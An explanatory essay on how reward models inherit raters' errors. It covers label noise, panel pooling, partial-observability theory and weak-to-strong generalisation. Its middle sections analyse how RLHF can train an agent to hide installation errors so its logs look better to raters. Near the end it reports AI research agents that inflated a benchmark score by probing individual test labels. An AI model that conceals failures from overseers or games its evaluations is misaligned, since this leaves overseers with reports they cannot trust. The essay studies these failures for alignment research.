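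Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic shift noise, which hardly affected accuracy even when applied to every label. Despite the name, the changes had no common direction, because each label moved one point up or down with equal probability. A one-point move can turn a slight preference into a tie but never into the opposite preference. Neither this test nor the earlier one made most labels wrong for one recognisable kind of answer.

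Random errors are easier to deal with because they have no pattern. A model can reproduce a random mistake only by memorising it, which doesn't help it predict the next rating. A mistake that raters share does help to predict new ratings, and it also survives the usual methods of cleaning data. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran five public preference datasets through Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that look implausible given the rest of the data. It flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the labels in each. These figures are at best an estimate of inconsistency, since labels that all err in the same way look plausible together.

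Pan and colleagues propose a training method that discards ratings that conflict with those of similar outputs. On one dataset with deliberately flipped labels, the method reduced the mean squared error of the model's predictions from 0.083 to 0.063. But if 70% of raters prefer the worse summary, the conflicting ratings that the method would discard are those of the 30% who were right. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail if the noise resembles genuine patterns.

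Random errors can also produce a systematic error when they are more frequent for some qualities than for others. Suppose 90% of attentive raters prefer a polite answer to a rude one, and 90% prefer an accurate answer to an inaccurate one. Everyone notices rudeness, but half the raters don't check the facts and vote at random when accuracy is the only difference, so the vote for accuracy falls to 70%. Both majorities are still correct, but politeness is worth 2.2 points and accuracy only 0.85. A reward model that adds the two will score a polite, inaccurate answer 1.35 points above a rude, accurate one. If every rater had been attentive, the two answers would have tied. Inconsistent ratings may not be purely random either, since the less consistent raters studied by Ghafouri and colleagues were also more lenient.

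### A panel of noses

Smell is a good test of pooling because no instrument measures what a substance smells like, so researchers rely on trained panels. Lee, Mayhew and colleagues (2023), in *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception*, trained a neural network on about 5,000 molecules that two fragrance databases describe with words such as "creamy" and "grassy". At least 15 trained panellists then smelled 400 new molecules and rated each one twice on 55 such words. The network predicted the ratings from each molecule's structure alone. Its prediction was closer to the panel's average than the median panellist was for 53% of the 323 molecules left after quality checks. An older type of model did so for 41%.

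One person's smell ratings are noisy, which is why a model can outperform a single rater. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) reports on a different set of ratings, in which 55 people judged the pleasantness of 480 molecules. Removing each person's average and each molecule's average left 68% of the variance.

When the same person smelled the same molecule again, these leftovers correlated at only 0.31. By this measure, about 21% of the variance (0.68 × 0.31) reflects stable personal taste, and about 47% doesn't repeat even within one person. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* also found that other people's ratings barely predicted a person's leftovers. When deviations are unrelated from person to person, averaging over 15 people cuts their variance to a fifteenth.

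Averaging helps less when there are few people to average. *Grounding olfactory perception in language* (Mascart, Tran and colleagues, 2026) compared written descriptions of the same molecules from three databases. Pairs of descriptions had an average similarity of 0.58, where 1 means identical. Averaging two descriptions raised the similarity to the third only slightly, to 0.61. The researchers point out that a model trained to predict averages could therefore agree with people more closely than people agree with each other, though their own model reached only 0.51.

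These results support pooling, but they don't show that a model perceived anything the panel could not. Lee and colleagues scored the network against the panel's average, so any disagreement counted as the network's mistake, even if the panel was wrong. The panel's consistency also limited the score, since its average ratings correlated at 0.80 when it smelled the molecules again. In later work on the strength of smells, *A quantitative framework for predicting odor intensity across molecule and mixtures* (Pellegrino, Samoilova and colleagues, 2025) reports that predictions correlated at 0.87 with ratings for molecules the model had not seen. In that study, the panel's average ratings correlated at 0.97 with its repeat ratings.

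The panel in the 2023 study made shared errors because some samples were impure. Panellists described one compound as buttery, sweet and dairy-like, but chemical analysis traced the smell to diacetyl, a well-known buttery contaminant. Fifteen more panellists smelling the same sample would have repeated the mistake. Another compound smells floral when pure, but its sample contained a piney impurity. The panel described it as both piney and floral, and the network predicted both smells without access to the sample. It may have learned the association from similar molecules in the databases. Lee and colleagues removed 32 molecules from the test because of known or suspected contamination, which they could do only because they had laboratory equipment to check the samples independently of the panel.

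Even without contamination, a panel's average partly reflects who was on it and how they gave their ratings. Huang and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Predictive Accuracy*, used ratings of intensity, pleasantness and familiarity to work out how similar each pair of molecules seemed to a panel. Random halves of the same panel agreed well, with correlations of 0.74 in one panel and 0.86 in another, but the correlation between the two panels was only 0.33 for the 63 molecules both had rated. Agreement between halves of one panel therefore overstates how well its average would match another panel's. No panel, however large, would smell carbon monoxide, so a model trained on its ratings would correctly predict "odourless" but learn nothing about the danger.

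### Yudkowsky's item 20 and the label-noise objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, discusses raters' shared errors in item 20 of his essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best explanation of their answers must therefore also predict these errors, including the higher scores raters give to outputs that mislead them. On this view, even a model that learns human feedback accurately will learn a distorted description of what people want.

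In the earlier comparison, where 70% of raters choose the worse summary, a reward model that correctly favours the better summary, predicting a 70% vote for it, has an average loss of 0.95. A model that predicts a 70% vote for the worse summary has a loss of 0.61. If a tenth of all comparisons are like this and the two models are otherwise identical, the second model's overall loss is lower by 0.034. Training therefore favours the second model, provided it can recognise the misleading comparisons. Any test that uses further votes from the same raters also favours it.

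Zack M. Davis presents the label-noise objection in a dialogue between two fictional characters. The more optimistic one points out that networks can learn to recognize digits even with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as no single wrong label is as common as the right one. That character then asks why biased human ratings should do more than make an AI system slightly worse.

The objection holds for slips, fatigue, careless clicks and personal quirks that differ from rater to rater. It also holds for some systematic errors. If smooth prose misleads 30% of raters and the rest choose correctly, the model will still rank the better summary first, though by a smaller margin than it should. But the correct label has to be more common for each kind of output that the model can tell apart, and an overall majority of correct labels doesn't guarantee that. Raters could be right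 in 95% of comparisons and still be wrong in nearly all of those where the evidence is deep in a log. The experiments by Rolnick and colleagues did not include errors concentrated in this way, because the wrong labels could depend on which digit an image showed but never on the particular image.

Yudkowsky is right about those pockets. OpenAI's evaluators all watched the robot hand through the same camera, so most of them misjudged that pose, and a hundred more evaluators would have made the same mistake. But his description doesn't fit every error. A preference for long or confident answers is easy to describe and therefore easy to learn, but no short rule explains why one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Item 20 also concerns a model that learns the ratings perfectly. Real reward models learn them imperfectly, and a strong one may filter out some of its raters'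 errors, particularly rare or complicated ones.

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue about item 20, one participant asks why a reward model that is a little off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. The other replies that the word "bias" is misleading because it suggests ratings that are slightly wrong everywhere. An approximation would be fine if it were roughly right in every situation, but human ratings are roughly right in some situations and wildly wrong in others. Whether that leads to catastrophe depends on how hard developers train a policy on the scores and whether the policy finds the situations where the scores are wildly wrong.

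The participant gives the example of a theme park, where waiting in line might take up 95% of a visit but only 30% of the memory of it. A survey of a thousand visitors that evening would average out differences in their moods and measure precisely how enjoyable people remember the day being. It would still underweight the hours in line, because most visitors would have forgotten them in the same way.

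## What ratings leave undetermined when raters see only part of what happened

When raters can't see everything an AI system did, they guess at the rest, and their ratings depend on the guess. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this situation mathematically and gives the most precise version of the argument that reward models inherit their raters' limits. It also shows where that argument can fail, because a developer who knows how raters guess can sometimes recover values that the ratings distort.

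### Histories, observations and beliefs

Suppose an AI agent installs software on someone's computer. At each step the computer is in some state, such as "drivers installed" or "installation failed". A history s is the whole sequence of states. Each state has a reward, and the history's return, G(s), is the sum of these rewards. The return serves as the history's true value.

The rater sees only an observation o, such as a log file. Lang and colleagues write B(s | o) for the probability that the rater gives to history s after seeing o. The rater values the observation at the average return under this belief:

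(B·G)(o) = Σ (over all s) B(s | o) × G(s).

If a rater thinks a log has a 70% chance of coming from a history worth 1 and a 30% chance of coming from a history worth −5, the log is worth 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8 to that rater. B is a table with a row for each observation and a column for each history.

Raters then choose between observations by the Bradley–Terry rule, with these averages in place of the true returns:

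P(o preferred to o′) = σ((B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)).

The paper also multiplies the difference by a constant that reflects how consistently raters choose, but this constant doesn't affect the argument. If raters see every history in full, their choices depend directly on G, without B. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2023 that unlimited comparisons then determine every return up to a constant added to all of them, which is enough to find the best policy.

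Standard RLHF makes no allowance for B. It treats a choice between two logs as a choice between the two histories that produced them. If each history always produces the same observation O(s), then with unlimited data the reward model learns

G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)).

G_obs is how good a history looks to the rater, not how good it is. Giving the reward model the full history as input doesn't help, because two histories with the same log receive the same ratings. Training then favours the policy with the highest average G_obs. Lang and colleagues show that the same holds for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

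### An empty log

In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1. The agent can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also make the install command discard error messages. Hiding a failure this way subtracts a further r, because the user would rather know about it. The possible returns are 11 for success, 1 for stopping after the drivers, −4 for a visible failure and −4 − r for a hidden one.

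A hidden failure and a decision to stop leave the same log, which confirms the drivers and contains nothing about CUDA. Let h be the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure on seeing this log. The rater values the log at

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r).

A visible failure is worth −4 to the rater, so hiding a failure looks better than admitting it whenever

h < 5 / (5 + r).

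If r is 1, the threshold is 83%. A rater who is 80% sure that the agent has hidden a failure still values the silent log at −3.8, slightly above the honest error message, because there is a 20% chance that nothing went wrong, whereas the error message confirms a failure. The threshold falls as raters object more strongly to concealment, to 50% for r = 5 and 20% for r = 20.

The table applies these formulas to two of the cases that Lang and colleagues simulated, both with r = 1. In the first, the installation succeeds half the time and h is 50%. In the second, it succeeds 10% of the time and h is 90%.

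| After installing the drivers, the agent | Case 1: true return | Case 1: how it looks | Case 2: true return | Case 2: how it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and discards errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, discarding errors looks best to the rater, so training selects it even though logging them is better. In the second case, the agent should stop, but a suspicious rater sees the silent log as a probable cover-up, so training selects an installation attempt that will almost certainly fail. The attempt's only advantage is that the rater can't misread its log, and it is worth 3.5 points less than stopping.

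Making raters more or less suspicious wouldn't solve the second problem. An attempt with discarded errors leaves the same log as stopping if it fails, and a log showing success if it succeeds. So as long as success is possible, the attempt looks better than stopping, whatever the value of h.

In a second example, the absence of a log message can be a good sign. The agent has installed Python and may go on to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The user gains 5 points if that installation succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. By default the log records only errors, so it contains nothing about NumPy if the installation worked or if the agent never tried. With a "verbose" setting, a successful installation produces a confirmation, but also a long log that loses the user 1 point.

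With an even chance of success, the default installation is worth 2 on average, the verbose one 1.5 and skipping NumPy 0. Standard RLHF never selects the default, because it always looks worse to raters than skipping. The default produces a silent log only when it succeeds, whereas skipping produces one every time. If raters think a silent log has more than a 30% chance of meaning success, RLHF selects skipping. If they think the chance is lower, it selects the verbose installation.

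Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training on the choices of a simulated rater. In the CUDA example, the learned behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, it did so in all but four of the settings they tried.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The examples illustrate two kinds of failure, which Lang and colleagues define by comparing a policy with a reference policy. A policy's overestimation error is the average amount by which its histories look better than they are, with a history that doesn't look better counted as 0. Its underestimation error is the average amount by which they look worse than they are.

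- **Deceptive inflation** means that the policy has a larger overestimation error than the reference policy and looks better to the rater.
- **Overjustification** means that the policy has a smaller underestimation error than the reference policy but a lower true return.

Discarding the error messages is deceptive inflation. The hopeless CUDA installation is overjustification, because it gives up too much to spare the rater a mistaken suspicion. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an advisor and uses all of it to describe the past week in detail. The advisor is better informed, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

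Their central theorem assumes that each history always produces the same observation and that raters choose by the rule above. It states that if a policy looks best to the raters but isn't truly best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to any truly best policy that doesn't look best.

The proof is short. For any policy,

average appearance − average true return = overestimation error − underestimation error.

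The learned policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the left side of the equation must be larger for the learned policy. This requires a larger overestimation error, a smaller underestimation error, or both. In the first case in the table, the true return is 0.5 lower and the overestimation error is 1.5 higher, so the learned policy looks 1 point better.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), which concerns agents whose evaluators lack the time to check everything, gives the same interpretation of the theorem. An inferior policy can look best only if the evaluators' errors in its favour exceed its shortfall in true return.

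A policy can therefore meet the definition of "deceptive" without any plan to mislead or any representation of the rater. Training only has to make the policy more likely to do whatever produced good-looking logs. The theorem also doesn't establish that a failure will happen or how severe it would be. In the first case of the table, for example, standard RLHF would lead to the best policy if the rater's suspicion exceeded 83%.

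The theorem also assumes an idealised rater, who calculates average returns correctly and differs from a perfect judge only in what they believe. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. Many real agents also write their own reports of what they did, which gives them an obvious opportunity for deception. The model leaves this out because its observations depend only on the state of the computer.

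Another assumption is that the rater's beliefs stay the same while the policy changes. If raters knew exactly which policy had produced the log and reasoned perfectly, the return a policy appeared to earn would, on average, equal its true return. A rater who knew that the agent always tries CUDA and discards errors would read a silent log as a failure, so the agent would gain nothing by hiding the error. But developers usually collect ratings before or during training. A rater who correctly judged that half of all silent logs hid a failure may be badly wrong about silent logs from the agent trained on those ratings.

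### When the developer knows what raters believe

Standard RLHF goes wrong here partly because it ignores B. A developer who knew B could look for returns that explain the ratings given the evaluators' beliefs. In the robot-hand case, knowing that evaluators believed the hand was holding the object, the developer could attribute their approval to grasping rather than to the pose.

Whether this works depends on how many different return functions would explain the same ratings. Suppose the rater sees a log that confirms a successful CUDA installation. The log is the same whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors, since there were none. The rater gives a 20% chance to the version with discarded errors and 80% to the version without. Now raise the value of the first version by 8 and lower the value of the second by 2. The rater's average changes by

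0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 2 = 0,

so every rating stays as it was. Raising one by 800 and lowering the other by 200 also changes nothing. A learner that settled on these values would train the agent to discard errors at every opportunity, and no further comparison of the same kind would count against them.

Lang and colleagues describe all such changes at once. A change G′ to the returns leaves the ratings alone if B·G′ = 0. The set of these changes is the kernel of B, written ker B. But some of them are impossible, because a return has to be a sum of rewards for states, and a state contributes the same reward in every history that contains it. Let Γ be the operation that turns rewards for states into returns for histories. The returns it can produce form its image, im Γ. The ambiguity that remains is the overlap of the two sets:

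ker B ∩ im Γ.

With unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of B, a learner can determine G up to an added constant and an added member of this set. If the set contains only 0, the ratings determine the best policy.

In the NumPy example it does contain only 0, although the rater still can't tell a quiet success from a skipped installation. The other logs provide the missing information. Runs in which the agent tries NumPy too early and fails show how much a failure lowers a run's value, and runs in which it installs Python first and then visibly fails show the value of that combination. Together, these give the value of installing Python and stopping. Suppose raters score the silent log 0.5 points above that value, and the developer knows that they give a 10% chance to a quiet success. A quiet success must then be worth 0.5/0.1 = 5 points more than stopping, which is correct.

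In the CUDA example, no comparison, even an indirect one, separates the values of the two kinds of successful installation, because they occur only in histories with identical logs. The developer would need different observations, or a trustworthy way to ask the agent what it had done.

Lang and colleagues tested belief-aware learning on both examples with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Each result was the same in all ten training runs.

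| Task | Chance of success | Rater's belief on seeing a silent log | Standard RLHF | Belief-aware learning | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | discards errors | discards errors | logs errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | logs errors | stops | stops |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | skips NumPy | default installation | default installation |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | verbose installation | default installation | default installation |

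Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of the four cases, and belief-aware learning found it in three. Lang and colleagues point out that one of the three was luck, because the ambiguity remained in the second CUDA case and the learner happened to settle on harmless values. The theory guarantees only the two NumPy results. Lang and colleagues also construct an example in which some of the returns that fit the ratings lead to a worse policy than standard RLHF would, so knowing B can do harm if the learner picks one of those returns.

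In practice nobody knows B exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. How small it has to be depends on the case. In the NumPy calculation, a developer who assumes a belief of 12% instead of 10% infers a value of 4.2 instead of 5, and one who assumes 2% infers 25. Errors matter most for explanations that raters hardly consider, because the ratings contain little information about them.

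### Beliefs about features

A table with a column for every possible history would be far too large for any real task, and people don't assign probabilities to thousands of complete histories. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace histories with features, which are properties people care about. Each history has a true strength for every feature, and each observation leads the rater to believe that the features have certain strengths. The true return is the sum of the true strengths, each multiplied by how much the rater values that feature. The rating is the same sum calculated with the believed strengths.

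One of their examples concerns code with four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. An evaluator scores four programs, one of which has a vulnerability. The evaluator misses it and believes that all four are free of vulnerabilities, so the scores contain no information about how much the evaluator would mind one. A learner could conclude that vulnerabilities are good and still fit the scores equally well.

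Lang and Forré then add a fifth program with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice. Suppose the evaluator gives this program −6 and gives 2 to the program with the missed vulnerability, and that the two are otherwise alike. The difference shows that the evaluator deducts 8 points for a vulnerability they notice. A developer who knows that the evaluator missed one can therefore correct the 2 to −6. A standard reward model that could detect vulnerabilities would treat the programs as equivalent and give both about −2, the average of the two ratings.

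The general condition is that the true features of every possible history must be a weighted sum of the features that the rater believed in on some occasion:

λ(s) ∈ span{ε(o)},

where λ(s) lists the true strengths for history s and ε(o) lists the strengths that the rater believes in after seeing o. If the condition holds, the ratings determine all the true returns. It doesn't require the rater to judge every output correctly. It does require that the rater sometimes notice each kind of flaw, and that the noticed cases be varied enough to separate the value of one feature from another.

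This is an exception to the claim that a reward model can track only what its raters perceive, because the corrected score for the fourth program reflects a flaw that the evaluator didn't see in it. But the correction requires information from outside the ratings, since something else has to detect the vulnerability and establish that the evaluator overlooked it. The method therefore breaks the third premise of the inheritance argument. It also assumes that the values of features simply add up and, in its basic form, that raters can give exact scores instead of comparisons.

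Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models could supply the missing information. One model would represent what is true of an output, and another what a rater believes about it. The developer would fit a set of weights that predicts ratings from the second model's internal features, then apply the same weights to the first model's features to score new outputs. The method requires both models to represent features in the same way and the second to miss what the rater misses. To get the second model, the developer might prompt a model to think like a typical evaluator, or use a version from earlier in training, when it was less capable. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal and report no experiments.

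The proposal is simpler if raters lack information but not skill. The developer shows the reward model only what the raters saw while fitting it, then gives it the full record when it scores the policy. In the robot-hand case, the reward model would learn from the misleading front view that people approve of grasping, and could then use a side view to check whether the hand was touching the object. Standard RLHF with full records would instead pair the side view of a failed grasp with approval, teaching the reward model that a gap between hand and object is acceptable.

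### Finding out what raters believe

Ratings may also depend on what raters expect the system to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) studies comparisons of partial attempts, where the rater has to imagine how each would continue. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for crossing a narrow ledge or 6 for taking a road, but loses 20 if it falls off the ledge. A rater who sees the first few steps and expects the robot to walk perfectly from then on will prefer the ledge. If the trained robot falls one time in five, the ledge is worth only 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average, so the robot has been trained to prefer the worse route. The rater can see everything that has happened so far and is wrong only about the robot's abilities.

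The researchers also tested whether such beliefs affect real ratings. They used priming (cues given beforehand) to change what human participants believed about an agent's abilities, and the participants' preferences changed by a statistically significant amount. This shows that raters' beliefs about a system can change their ratings of it, but not that a developer could measure those beliefs well enough to correct for them.

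Existing collections of ratings offer little help in measuring B. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), they typically contain the prompt, the candidate answers and the rater's choice. Some identify the rater, but they rarely include direct measures of the rater's condition or what the rater had seen before. A developer with only such data would have to guess B from the same choices that B is supposed to explain.

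Asking raters to explain themselves isn't reliable either. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), a study of whether RLHF annotators notice when someone swaps their choices, cites an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position, and they gave reasons based on differences that didn't exist. Questions about a specific fact, such as "Do you think the agent tried to install CUDA?", might work better, because raters give their view of an event rather than the cause of their own choice.

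### Telling values from mistakes

So far the developer has known that raters try to pick the output with the higher return and go wrong only through false beliefs. Without an assumption like this, ratings hardly constrain which values the raters could have. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this for behaviour in general, which includes giving ratings.

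A person's behaviour can be modelled with a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. A rater who picks the tenant's summary that omits the unpaid rent may want a complete summary and have missed the omission, may care only about smooth prose and have judged perfectly, or may want the least useful summary and be bad at finding it.

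Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so observing more behaviour wouldn't solve the problem. They add that an AI system with no further information can't choose a safe policy. Whatever policy it follows, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

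Scientists usually choose among explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Three absurd explanations are always about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants only to do exactly what they do, and succeeds.
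- The person wants the opposite of that, and fails every time.

They also show that reversing a sensible explanation hardly lengthens it. A person who wants R and plans with p behaves the same as one who wants −R and plans with a version of p that reverses every reward before acting on it, and the program describing the second person needs only two extra minus signs.

The main reply is that the same argument would also undermine physics. A physicist could split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in absurd ways, such as an empty starting point and a single law that lists everything that ever happens, yet physicists expect the simplest theory to be close to the truth. The absurd explanations of a person's behaviour must contain a description of that behaviour, so they can't be shorter than its shortest description. That shortest description might be the sensible one,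 with real wants and real biases, and no one has shown otherwise.

The reply identifies a weak point, because Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are nearly as short as possible but only conjecture that the sensible one is longer. To support this conjecture, they argue that human biases are intricate, that judgments of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person, and that centuries of thought have produced no simple formula for separating wants from errors. All of that could be true even if the sensible explanation were the shortest available.

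The reply is weaker against the reversed explanation, which is only slightly longer than the sensible one. A physicist can use either of two theories that make identical predictions, but an AI system that acts on what people want must distinguish R from −R, because they call for opposite actions.

The modest assumption that people usually choose what they want is enough to rule out the reversal. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and observe that people must already share many of them, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Finer distinctions need stronger assumptions. In one well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. Most observers would call paying more for that reason a mistake, but would call it a preference if someone paid more for chocolate because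 it tasted better, even though the behaviour in both cases is paying a higher price.

Reward models face the same problem with confident answers. In Xing's formula, η covers any influence on the rater that is unrelated to true value. The votes don't show whether a preference for confident prose belongs in η, as a bias, or in Δ, as part of what makes an answer good, so a developer who wants to remove the bias has to decide that first.

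Experiments on raters can settle some cases that observation can't. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that a biased user in one environment can remain forever indistinguishable from an unbiased user in another to an AI system that only watches their actions. Confirmation bias, in which people's existing beliefs distort how they take in new evidence, becomes identifiable when the reward is set to zero for a block of trials.

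A developer could do something similar with the empty log by showing raters the missing error message and asking them to choose again. If the raters change their minds, they probably valued a working installation already and were mistaken about what had happened. That conclusion still assumes that the informed choice is the one that counts. Defining true value as what raters would endorse with full information and ability relies on the same assumption, which no number of ratings could establish.

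## When a reward model outperforms the supervisor that trained it

Correcting for raters' mistaken beliefs requires information from outside the ratings. A reward model may have some of it from pretraining, the language model's earlier training on human writing. In the tenant's case, that writing includes legal advice and forum posts in which unpaid rent decides the outcome. The ratings might then only need to teach the model that good summaries keep what matters to the reader, and the model could apply this standard even to summaries that the raters misjudged.

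If so, the third premise of the inheritance argument is false, because something other than the ratings also affects what the reward model scores highly. The idea is hard to test with people, because when raters can't tell which output is better, the researchers often can't either, so they have nothing to check the model against. The usual experiment uses a small language model in place of the human raters.

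### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI, set up the experiment in three steps:

1. Train a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers to some task. Then have it label new examples, some of which it will get wrong.
2. Train a much larger pretrained model, the student, on these labels alone.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, the best that the student could reasonably reach.

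Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs if the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor. The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures by how much:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

In one test the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labelled 56.6% of photographs correctly. The student used a newer vision model that had learned from images without any labels. It reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 0.42. A student that copied all of AlexNet's answers would have had a PGR of 0.

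PGR is the share of the gap between the supervisor's performance and the student's ceiling that the student recovers, so a student can have a high PGR and still perform poorly. A smaller student in the same test reached only 60.7%, but its PGR was 0.58 because its ceiling was 63.7%.

### Results from 2023

Burns and colleagues used language models from the GPT-4 family for their main experiments. The largest was pretrained with up to ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. On 22 sets of language questions, the students recovered more than a fifth of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to 0 with the smallest supervisors and above 0.4 when supervisor and student were closer in size.

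The third task was to predict which ChatGPT answers people preferred, which is what a reward model does. PGR on this task was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. If the supervisor were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 75%, a student with a PGR of 0.1 would be right 61.5% of the time.

Simple changes to the training raised PGR. One adds a term to the loss that strengthens the student's own predictions, even those that contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For the reward models, first training the student on the text of the conversations, including the answers people had rejected but without labels showing which those were, raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. Also stopping the training at the best moment brought PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, but finding that moment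 required the correct answers, which a developer wouldn't have.

Burns and colleagues leave open why results were so much worse for reward modelling than for the language questions. The reward-modelling task used human preferences as its correct answers, so a PGR of 1 would only have meant that the student predicted people's choices as well as a large model trained directly on those choices does. It wouldn't have shown that the student detected anything people miss. The chess puzzles are a better test of this, because the best move doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

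### Methods found by AI agents

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, working with Anthropic, returned to preference comparisons in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with four billion on comparisons of chat answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, then spent five days proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

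One of the more successful methods, with a PGR of 0.78, combines the supervisor's labels with what the student could tell before any training on them:

1. Ask the untrained student which answer is better, using several wordings and presenting the answers in both orders. Its replies give a starting probability for each answer, and their spread shows how stable that probability is.
2. Estimate how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of comparison, such as those where it was unsure or where the student disagreed. This step uses no correct answers. It looks for the error rates that best explain the labels.
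3. Combine the starting probability with the supervisor's label by Bayes' rule to get a corrected label.
4. Train the student on the corrected labels, use its new predictions to estimate the error rates again, and go through another round.

Suppose the student starts with an 80% probability that answer A is better, but the supervisor chose B. On comparisons of this kind, the supervisor chooses B 70% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The corrected probability of A is

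(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.32 / 0.46 ≈ 70%,

so the method overrules the label. If the supervisor were more reliable on such comparisons, choosing B 90% of the time when B is better and 10% when A is, the probability of A would drop to 31% and the label would stand.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) for a pattern that distinguished better answers from worse ones, without using any labels. It then gave more weight to the supervisor's labels that matched this pattern. In both methods, the correction comes from pretraining, and the supervisor's labels mostly serve to identify the task. This is evidence against the third premise, at least when the models are small and the supervisor is also a model.

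The 0.97 figure is probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data also guided their search. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept the highest-scoring one, and some worked out the correct labels of individual test examples by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed. The methods' performance on tasks the agents had not worked on is a better check. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached 0.94 on judging solutions to maths problems and 0.47 on judging code. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse than its supervisor on code.

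The researchers also tested one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and preference data. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the Bayesian method above, so the result is little evidence of how the method with a PGR of 0.97 would perform at that scale. Wen, Qiu and colleagues attribute the failure to Sonnet's starting probabilities, which were too close to even. In the example, a starting probability of 52% for A instead of 80% would give a corrected value of 38%, and the supervisor's wrong label would not be corrected. The researchers had asked Sonnet to choose between A and B immediately, and they suspect that letting it reason first would produce a stronger signal.

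### Why a student does not copy every mistake

The student is trained only to match the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. A student with enough data and flexibility to match them perfectly would have a PGR of 0. The student can outperform its supervisor only if something prevents that perfect match, possibly a limit on what the student can represent.

A linear student scores an output by adding up features it already computes, each multiplied by a weight. Training changes only the weights. Suppose the supervisor's scores contain two unrelated errors. One adds or subtracts 2 points depending on the output's length, and the other adds or subtracts 1 point depending on a quirk of the supervisor's. The average squared error is 2² + 1² = 5.

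Two students trained on the same labels from the same supervisor can have different errors. If a student has a feature for length but none that tracks the quirk, it reproduces the length error but not the quirk error, which leaves a squared error of 4. A student with a feature for the quirk but none for length has a squared error of 1.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version of this:

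student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the labels it trained on. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit. The supervisor's error is 5, and the student that can represent length has a misfit of 1, so its error is at most 5 − 1 = 4. The other student has a misfit of 4, so its error is at most 1.

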